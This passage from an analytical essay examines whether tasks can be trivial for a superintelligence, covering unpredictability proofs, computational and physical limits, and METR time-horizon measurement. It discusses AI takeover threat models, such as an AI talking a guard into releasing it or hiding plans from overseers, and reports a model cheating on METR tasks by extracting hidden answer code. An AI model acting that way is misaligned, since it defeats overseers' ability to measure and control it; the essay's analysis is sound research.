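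Our failure to think of a way to do a task is therefore little evidence about whether a way exists, though people often argue from it that the task must be very hard. An 11th-century builder who argued like this about cooling houses would have been wrong. But he also couldn't think of a way to build a wheel that turns for ever without being pushed, and nobody has managed that since. The two problems may have looked much alike to him. So our failure to imagine a method doesn't support the claim that the task is trivial either.

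We can have evidence that some tasks are impossible for an agent of any ability. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two arguments of this kind. The first is that we understand chemistry well enough to believe that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Lead and gold differ in their nuclei, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons but leave nuclei unchanged. The second, weaker argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. Their absence would be harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, which is some evidence that no agent can achieve it.

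The second step of the no-content objection is therefore false in general. A claimant can always appeal to a still more capable agent, but that doesn't help when the obstacle does not depend on capability. The claim that a smart enough chemist could overcome such an obstacle has content, and it is almost certainly false.

### A proof that smarter agents are unpredictable

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. That contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

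The proof works only if "predict its decisions" means predicting all of them. A beginner can predict a chess engine's move with certainty when it has only one legal move. A better player might predict 90% of the engine's moves. If her errors are independent, her chance of predicting all forty moves in a game is about 1.5%. If she played the moves she predicted, about four per game would differ from the engine's, and one of those could lose the game. Predicting even most of the engine's decisions therefore does not make her its equal. Yampolskiy says that better-than-random prediction remains possible.

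It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as the agent. If a chess engine always plays the same move in the same position, even a terrible player can predict its every move by running a copy. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* excludes this case by stipulating that the predictor has no machine to help her. But a reader asked in a comment whether a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations on paper. In principle she could, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so if she checked one position a second without sleeping, she would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. She could therefore predict its moves only if she had no time limit, and she would have no more insight into chess than before.

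The developers of an AI may be able to find out what it will do by running a copy of it on the same inputs. Yampolskiy's proof does not show that this would fail. But developers might be unable to do this because they cannot foresee or reproduce the inputs that the AI will meet outside the laboratory.

The conclusion also holds only in certain domains. A person who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly is a superintelligence's equal at that game, but not at anything else. Arbital therefore limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, a condition missing from Yampolskiy's version. Even in tic-tac-toe, a perfect player may be unable to predict which of several equally good moves her opponent will choose, but this is not because the superintelligence is smarter.

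The proof does not rule out predicting outcomes. An amateur can know that the engine will win without knowing a single move to play, so this knowledge does not make her as smart as the engine, and the proof's contradiction does not arise. Yampolskiy agrees that we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He quotes Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom may be wrong about what it would want or what physics allows, but the proof is not evidence that he is.

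"Trivial" describes the outcome of an attempt and the effort it takes, so someone who accepts the proof can still either hold or deny that a given task is trivial for a superintelligence. The proof also gives weaker support than Yampolskiy supposes for his conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible. The conclusion would follow if safety required us to predict each action, but we can sometimes rule out an action without predicting what the agent will do instead. For example, a chess program whose code discards illegal moves will never play one, even though nobody can say which legal move it will play next.

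### Fixing the agent before the task

The no-content objection starts by assuming that we know nothing about the agent except that it is far more capable than us. A speaker can answer this by describing the agent without mentioning the disputed task. MIRI does so with its example of a small nation of brilliant scientists, which sets a minimum for the agent's capability.

Once the floor is set, evidence can affect the argument about the prison guard. At ten thousand times human speed, each scientist would have more than nine years to think about what to say to him during one eight-hour shift. We can then use the long record left by negotiators, interrogators and confidence tricksters to ask how much preparation helps in persuading an unwilling person. If teams with months to prepare had rarely done better than teams with an hour, that would count against the claim, and the claimant could no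 longer reply by supposing a smarter agent. The floor also rules out the circular version of the argument, because we could check whether a system had reached the floor before it met a guard.

A floor is a lower bound on ability, so a task that would be trivial for the small nation would also be trivial for any agent that can do everything the nation can using no more resources. If the nation would fail at a task, a more capable agent might still succeed. But MIRI has only stipulated the floor, which leaves open whether AI will reach it. MIRI argues that the floor is a minimum because transistors can switch millions to billions of times faster than synapses, and because digital minds should be able to think better thoughts and share them more easily. But how fast a mind thinks depends on how many steps each thought takes as well as how fast its components switch, and nobody knows the number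 of steps for a machine that does not yet exist.

The size of the nation matters as well. Grace argues that whether AI systems could take over depends on how much thinking they do in total. If together they were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably couldn't, but if they matched a million present-day civilisations, they probably could. She points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. One superhuman physicist would not have found building the atomic bomb trivial, and MIRI's nation would also have needed factories to make the uranium and plutonium. To judge whether a task is trivial for an agent, we need to know what the task requires as well as the floor on the agent's capability.

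Anyone who calls a task trivial must first show that it is possible. An existence proof does this by pointing to something that has already happened. Prisoners have sometimes talked guards into helping them escape, which shows that some guards can be persuaded, but not that every guard can be. Arguments about AI more often appeal to evolution. Arbital mentions that natural selection, working on strings of DNA, eventually produced humans, so the laws of physics must allow matter to form a general intelligence.

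One success does not show that an agent would nearly always succeed, or that it would need few resources to do so. Evolution needed more than three billion years and an immense number of organisms to produce humans. We also can't infer evolution's success rate from our own existence. Intelligent beings exist to look back only on planets where evolution has produced them, so we would see one success whether this happens on every planet with life or on one in a trillion.

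The common argument that an intelligent designer should do far better than evolution, because evolution is blind, is only sometimes right. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and engineers built aircraft that flew faster than sound within a lifetime of the first powered aeroplane. Stars show that nuclear fusion can release energy, but after some seventy years of work no fusion power station supplies electricity to the public.

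## Limits that apply to every agent

Proofs that no agent can do something are rarer than proofs that it can be done. One of the clearest concerns a cipher called the one-time pad. The sender writes a message as a string of zeros and ones, tosses a coin for each digit, and changes the digit if the coin lands heads. The list of tosses is the key, which only the sender and recipient have. Anyone who intercepts the encrypted message learns only its length, because every possible message of that length would produce the same encrypted text under exactly one list of tosses, and all the lists are equally likely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof of this in 1949. Without the key, a superintelligence would learn no more from the encrypted text than a child would, though it might have a better idea beforehand of what the sender was likely to write.

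Hardly any of the tasks people call trivial for a superintelligence have a proof like Shannon's. Critics usually argue instead that a task takes too much computing, that it depends on events nobody can predict, or that humans already do it about as well as possible.

### Costs that double

Computer scientists describe how hard a problem is by how fast the work needed to solve it grows with its size. In 3-SAT, a standard example, the task is to determine whether n switches can be set so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and it is met if at least one of those switches is in its named position. Checking one setting of all the switches is easy, but there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a computer that is a million times faster can try every setting for only about 20 more switches in the same time, whether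 the slower computer could handle 40 switches or 400.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to handle 33 more switches by trying every setting. Until October 2026, the best of the cleverer methods took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps for n switches, so a millionfold gain in computing power added about 51 switches instead of 20.

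Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, used this kind of growth to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence. His example is computational chemistry, which calculates how molecules behave. Computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times since the field began in the 1950s, yet the calculations are still hard because the computation they need grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Naam thinks designing a mind is probably similar. If the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of two, since twice the work would produce 1.41 times the team's intelligence, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2.

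Naam says these problems are not linear, but nonlinear growth rates vary widely. Here is how much a trillion times more computing would help under four growth rates.

| Cost of a problem of size n | Largest solvable problem |
|---|---|
| n² | A million times larger |
| n³ | Ten thousand times larger |
| n⁷ | About 52 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | Larger by 40 units |

According to Naam, the fastest methods in chemistry scale as n² and are the least accurate. One accurate method in common use scales as n⁷. Only the last row comes close to a hard limit, and Naam gives no evidence that designing a mind belongs in that row.

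### Worst cases and ordinary cases

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies to Naam that an AI could "design" a mind as intelligent as itself by copying its own program, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power when a capable agent could get more. His main objection is that proofs about hard problems usually concern the worst case and the exact best answer, which an agent rarely needs.

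The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places, shows the difference between finding a good route and proving that it is the best. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a saving of less than 0.01%. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, to prove that no route was shorter. The March 2003 route would have been good enough for a delivery company. Gwern cites a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the best possible.

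Computer scientists have proved that the computation needed to play perfect chess on an n-by-n board grows exponentially with n. Programs still beat every human on the ordinary board, because they only have to play better than their opponents.

Naam also called some important cases of protein folding exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape with the lowest energy is a hard problem of the same kind as 3-SAT, even in simplified models. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a blind test of shape prediction and came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements for most of the proteins. It had learned from some 170,000 structures that experimenters had already worked out, and it compared each protein with related proteins in other species instead of searching through the possible shapes. The hardness theorem still holds, but it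 covers every possible chain, whereas evolution keeps the chains that fold reliably. Cells fold many of these in under a second, which was already a sign that natural proteins are not the worst cases.

AlphaFold 2 did a narrower task than the one Naam had in mind. It predicts a protein's final shape, not the path the chain takes to reach it, and it is less accurate for proteins that have few known relatives or no fixed shape. It also needed data from decades of other people's experiments, so an agent without that data would face a different and much harder task. Still, one computer can now predict the shape of most natural proteins in a few minutes, which was once a textbook example of an intractable problem. Anyone who argued from the exponential that no AI could do this would have been wrong.

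Ciphers don't fit Gwern's pattern, because their designers look for problems that are hard in ordinary cases too. A common type of cipher has a 128-bit key. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all, and one a million times faster would still take ten million years. With 256 bits, energy becomes an obstacle as well. Landauer's principle, one of the physical limits that Genewein and colleagues list, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. At room temperature, erasing one bit for each of the 2²⁵⁶ keys would take more energy than a trillion Suns give off in their lifetimes. A quantum computer could search the keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far too many. However, nobody has proved that such ciphers have no shortcut.

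Spies rarely attack a cipher directly. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency intercepts computers in the post to plant hardware in them, taps the private cables between data centres and steals keys. He counts this as changing the problem, like painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots never have to find their own way. Whether changing the problem counts as success depends on the task. Stealing a key is enough if the task is to read one person's email, but not if it is to work out the key from the encrypted text.

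Gwern's other argument is that small advantages compound. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, then world champion. The rating formula predicts a score of 94% for a player with that lead. If that is Komodo's chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. This is a good reason to think that, at least in contests, a slightly better agent can get much better results. When every step has to succeed, as in the child's long multiplication, small chances of error compound instead.

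### A limit that may have fallen

The first item on Gwern's list of ways round a complexity barrier is that the barrier may rest on a false conjecture. This may have happened in October 2026 with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows by at least some fixed factor with every added variable. OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its internal models had refuted it, and Anthropic published its own refutation. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine OpenAI's proof but warned people not to treat their involvement as a certificate. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old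 Computer Science Theory* quotes the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov as saying that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, accept the refutation but think it does little damage. The new algorithms replace the n in 2ⁿ with a multiple of n log log n / √(log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we ignore the log log n, the exponent per switch halves only when log n quadruples, as it does between a thousand switches and a trillion. The results are still consistent with a 1990 conjecture that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n⁰·⁹⁹ or any other fixed power of n below 1. Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds derived from the 1999 hypothesis also follow from the 1990 conjecture with a tiny loss, so that an exponent of n⁰·⁵ becomes, say, n⁰·⁴⁹⁹.

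No one can use the new algorithms. Majdoddin (2026) calculates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint he wrote with Anthropic's Claude models, that Anthropic's approach cannot beat existing methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, even if people improve its details. The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. OpenAI's algorithm beats existing methods only on even larger problems. A critic who cited the hypothesis in September as a law that binds every agent was probably wrong, but the refutation has not made any 3-SAT problem that fits in the universe easier to solve.

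Some conjectured limits may now have been proved. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs on 23 November that some formulas are simple to define but impossible to compute efficiently by arithmetic. Three independent proof-checking programs have accepted Anthropic's version, though nobody has documented a full review by mathematicians. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* describes another claimed proof, that for problems with no special structure, switching to a quantum computer would not exponentially reduce the number of times an agent has to consult the input.

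### Twelve bounces

An agent with unlimited computing power would still have trouble with pinball. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considers a simplified version on a flat, frictionless table with three round disks in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The player launches the ball and wants it to keep bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

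Suppose the ball is heading for a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. If it strikes at an angle θ away from head-on, then b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path a tiny distance db to one side strikes at a slightly different angle, θ + dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ. A ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrives, so the difference doubles, and the two paths separate at an angle of 2dθ. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the balls are at least 2L dθ apart, or (2L/(R cos θ)) db. Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the distance between the paths by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

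If each bounce off a disk multiplies an error in the ball's position by 5, twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. Two balls that start an atom's width apart, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, end up 2.4 cm apart, so one could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it. Placing the ball a thousand times more precisely lets a player predict about 4.3 more bounces (log 1,000 / log 5). A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces, and she would have to be a million times more precise to reach twelve.

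AI Impacts overstates the case when it says that quantum mechanics rules out doing better than this. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, the uncertainty principle begins to matter at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is ten million times smaller than an atom. Precision at that scale would allow about ten more bounces, if the player could stop the disks from vibrating and remove every molecule of air. Even then, the limit is only a little over twenty bounces, so no agent could know at launch where the ball would be after thirty.

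An agent may not need to know which gap the next ball will take. It cannot predict that, but after watching a few thousand launches it can say how often the ball escapes through each gap. Casinos make money from roulette in the same way. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but they can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

An agent that can intervene can try to control an unstable process instead of predicting it. Gwern quotes a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." If the rules let a player nudge the ball after every bounce, an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to about half a millimetre before she corrects it, so it never builds up. Professional pinball players use a simpler method. AI Impacts notes that they catch the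 ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that returns it to them, so it seldom enters the chaotic part of the table.

Dyson was summarising a lecture on the weather, though, and some seventy years later nobody can steer a hurricane. To steer one, an agent would need detailed measurements, a forecast of what each push would do, and some way to push. Greater intelligence does not by itself provide the measurements or the means to push, so how far an agent can replace prediction with control depends on what it can observe and move.

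### How much room is left

Pinball has a low ceiling for every agent, but whether a superintelligence would do much better than people depends on how close people already are to that ceiling. Grace gave the Rubik's cube as an example of little headroom, but she meant reliability. If the task is only to solve the cube, a superintelligence has almost nothing to add, but it would win every race against people. There is plenty of room to solve the cube faster or in fewer moves. The fastest people take about three seconds and fifty or so moves. A robot has done it in about a tenth of a second, and in 2010 mathematicians proved by computer that 20 moves are always enough.

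Some human champions have played almost perfectly. A Canadian team proved in 2007 that draughts (checkers) is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and Marion Tinsley, the leading player of the 20th century, lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years. Even a perfect opponent would have drawn with him nearly every time. But people had played Go for over two thousand years when, around the start of 2017, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. So a long tradition of expert effort is weak evidence that the experts have reached the limit of possible play.

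The evidence is harder to interpret for politics and war, which experts predict badly. These events may be as unpredictable as the thirtieth bounce, in which case people may already predict them about as well as possible, or people may just be poor forecasters. Kaj Sotala leans towards the second explanation in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). He analyses expertise as a combination of recognising patterns and running mental simulations, and argues that AI could improve on humans at both. He accepts that prediction has real limits but concludes that AI could still do substantially better than we do.

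Forecasting tournaments partly support him. In those that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run from 2011, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days ahead, so the ordinary participants were well below the limit on accuracy. But comparing people doesn't show how far the best forecasters are from that limit. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. It is unclear how much of that lost accuracy a better forecaster could recover.

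### Difficulty without a human yardstick

Headroom compares the best possible performance with ours. A measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed in the 1970s leaves people out altogether. Take every program that produces a given answer. For each, add the length of the program in bits to the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of steps it runs for. The lowest total is the difficulty:

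Kt = min (program length + log₂ running time)

The logarithm comes from how an agent with no clues would have to search. If it tries programs in order of length and gives the longer ones a smaller share of its time, it finds a program of length l that runs for t steps after about 2ˡ × t steps, and the logarithm of that is l + log₂ t. José Hernández-Orallo, who works on measuring intelligence, extended the measure from answers to tasks by taking the minimum of this sum over programs that perform a task to an agreed standard. In the 1990s he used a related measure to write puzzles in which people had to continue a series such as a, d, g, j, and found that people did worse on puzzles that scored higher on the measure.

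We can apply this to the endgame of king and rook against king. One program stores the best move for each of the 262,144 arrangements of the pieces. There are never more than 22 legal moves, so five bits are enough for each entry, and the table takes about 1.3 million bits. Looking up a move might take a thousand steps, which adds 10 bits. A second program finds the best moves by working backwards from the possible checkmates. If a programmer can write it in 4,000 bits and it runs for a billion steps, which adds 30 bits, its total is 4,030 bits. The difficulty of the endgame is then at most 4,030 bits, for novices and engines alike.

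The total is "at most" this figure because someone may find a better program, as seems to have happened with 3-SAT. A computer could in principle check by trying every shorter program, but there are around 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ of them. The total also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for this endgame, the program would be a few bits long. The choice of language can outweigh everything else for small tasks, but it hardly matters for very complex ones.

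Most agents also start with some clues. An engine that already has the 4,000-bit program doesn't have to search for it. If we count only what the agent still has to find, the difficulty again depends on the agent, which the measure was meant to avoid.

The most serious problem for our purposes is that running time counts for very little once we take its logarithm. A program that tries every key of a 128-bit cipher can be short, perhaps 5,000 bits, and its enormous running time adds only about 130. A program that recognises cats in photographs may need millions of bits, yet a phone runs it in a fraction of a second. By Levin's measure, recognising cats is far harder than breaking the cipher. The measure reflects how hard a method is to discover from scratch, so a task with high Levin difficulty can still be trivial for an agent that already has the right program.

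Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical agent called AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected result. No agent can do better on average across all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more, though another agent may do better on a particular task. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. Even AIXI has to learn from what it observes, so it would need half a trillion tries on average to open the combination lock with a trillion settings.

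### What the limits rule out

Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence must at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They still expect it to face six kinds of limits: physics, the pace of events in real time, the manipulation of matter, incomplete knowledge, computational complexity and logic. But they admit that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

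The limits refute the claim that every task is trivial for a sufficiently capable agent. They also refute some specific claims, as long as the speaker keeps to the stated conditions. A superintelligence on Earth could not steer a vehicle on Mars around a falling rock, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes each way. It could not decrypt a one-time pad message without the key, or predict the thirtieth bounce at launch.

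When a limit rests on a conjecture, a refutation based on that limit is no more certain than the conjecture. Working out a 128-bit key from a scrambled message is very likely not trivial for any agent, but after October 2026 a critic should hesitate to call that certain.

Most of the claims people argue about involve tasks for which nobody has derived a limit, such as talking a guard into opening a door, hiding a plan from overseers or designing a molecular machine. To derive one, a complexity theorist would first have to state the problem exactly, including the size of its input, and then show that the agent needs an exact answer even in the worst case. Nobody has done either for the guard, though persuading him could still be very hard.

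## Measuring difficulty by testing agents on tasks

Nobody can calculate how hard it is to talk a guard into opening a door, but an experimenter could let many agents try it on many guards and count how often the door opens. Exam boards similarly use records of who answered what correctly to estimate how hard each question is and how able each pupil is. They often use item response theory, a family of statistical models that puts people's ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. Researchers now apply the same models to AI systems.

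### Ability minus difficulty

In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, each agent has one number for its ability and each task has one number for its difficulty. The agent's chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If the agent's ability equals the task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 99.3% at five. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

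A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that make the actual record of successes and failures most probable. Suppose one pupil solves 50% of the problems of type X and 73% of type Y, so Y is one unit easier than X. A second pupil solves 27% of the X problems, which puts her one unit below the first. The model predicts that she will solve half of the Y problems. If she solves only 10%, one number per pupil isn't enough to describe what the pupils can do.

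The model therefore makes predictions that can fail. These predictions depend only on the gaps between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of them. We can't interpret an ability of 7 until we know which tasks and agents are on the same scale.

### A thousand steps

Suppose an agent of ability 7 attempts a task of difficulty 2. The gap is 5, so the agent succeeds with probability 0.9933. On a task of difficulty −3, the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. If both tasks take the agent almost no effort, most people would call both trivial. A tester who watched 20 attempts at each would probably see no failures, since the chance of succeeding every time is 87% for the harder task and 99.9% for the easier one.

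Suppose a project has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, and that failures are independent. An agent with ability 7 finishes the project about 0.1% of the time if each step has difficulty 2, and about 96% of the time if each has difficulty −3. Even though each step of the harder project is trivial for this agent, it would need an ability of about 9.3 to have an even chance of finishing the whole project.

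Most projects are more forgiving than this. If the agent notices each failed step and can retry it once, a step of difficulty 2 fails for good only when both attempts fail, which happens about 0.0045% of the time. That is almost exactly the failure rate of the easier steps, so the agent now finishes the harder project 96% of the time too. Here, one chance to correct each mistake helps as much as five more units of ability. The retry doesn't help if the agent doesn't notice the mistake, can't undo it, or failed because it lacks a fact that it still won't have on the second try.

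To judge whether a whole project is trivial for an agent, we need to know how many steps it has, how often the agent fails at a step, and whether the agent can fix its mistakes.

### An agent that solves everything

Item response theory can give only a probable lower bound on the ability of an agent that never fails. Suppose the hardest part of a test is 20 tasks of difficulty 4, and an agent solves them all. An agent of ability 4 would do that about once in a million tests. At ability 7 the chance is 38%, at 10 it is 95%, and at 100 it is practically certain. A perfect score is always more likely at a higher ability, so there is no finite best estimate. The tester can conclude only that the ability is probably above 5.8, because a weaker agent would have had less than a 5% chance of solving every task.

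Statisticians can get a finite estimate of an agent's ability by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are rare. If the agent has a perfect score, that assumption alone sets the upper end of the estimate.

A task that every agent fails has the reverse problem, because the results put a lower bound on its difficulty but no upper bound. Claims about superintelligence usually have both problems, so the agent's ability could far exceed the task's difficulty, which would make the task trivial, or fall far short of it.

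### Hours of human work

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, so the measure doesn't depend on the AIs' own results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on tasks in software and AI research, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. It defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, this was about 110 minutes.

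METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the original tests ran each model about eight times on each task. METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is Rasch's formula with the logarithm of t in place of difficulty, except that b can vary from model to model.

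The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original set of tasks, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points fix b at about 0.58. If the curve kept that shape, the model would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less.

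That last figure is an extrapolation and should not be taken literally. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, explains why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR now runs a model six times on each task. An agent that succeeds all six times could easily have a true success rate of 70%, and a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is above 99.9%. So METR's tests can show that a model can do a task, but they rarely show that the task is trivial for it.

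Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about rapid AI progress, makes a similar complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He says a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. When people said in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph, he answered that there was plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and more at 95%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. That may be right, but the 99% horizon could still be a tiny fraction of the 50% one.

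The horizon also does not measure how long the AI works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR does not count a long batch of short jobs as a long task either. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. A multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

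These measurements leave out what an attempt costs the agent, which is the other half of the working sense of "trivial". METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, with a lot of uncertainty about the human costs. The best of these models could speed up training further,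 but at a substantial cost.

### Above sixteen hours

METR's tests now have the ceiling problem that item response theory predicts. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 (METR, 2026). The number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. On the new set, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. METR attributes these differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

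The next generation of models solved some of the hardest tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. He explains that METR brackets a model's ability between tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and was running out of tasks that this model couldn't do. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks in the original set were in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

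Cheating made the next result even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
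|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They differ so much partly because they measure different things. Finding the answer key is a different task from writing the program, and an agent that is very good at finding the key may leave us with no evidence about whether it can write the program. This happened with several of the most informative long tasks, where excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data.

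In November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure is second-hand and has no confidence interval. If it is right, it raises the ceiling to perhaps 40 hours, and the next model to solve nearly every task will again get only a lower bound.

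### Hard for people, hard for machines

Human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. Critics point out that this fails for a calculator. A person's work on a long multiplication grows with the product of the two factors' digit counts, while the calculator only needs the answer to fit on its display. The accountant's two-minute multiplication, 4,738 × 6,295, has an eight-digit answer, so a calculator with an eight-digit display gets it right at once. The same calculator can't show the answer to 20,000 × 5,000, which has nine digits and which most people can work out in their heads in a few seconds. A calculator has no meaningful time horizon on multiplication, because its success does not fall as the human time rises.

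AI models are less extreme, but METR's results show some of the same pattern. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If its chance of success depended only on how long a task takes a person, it would have had a roughly even chance on every attempt. With six runs per task, only about one task in thirty would have come out all successes or all failures, instead of two in three. A horizon is therefore an average over tasks that differ greatly in difficulty for the model, and it is a poor guide to any particular one.

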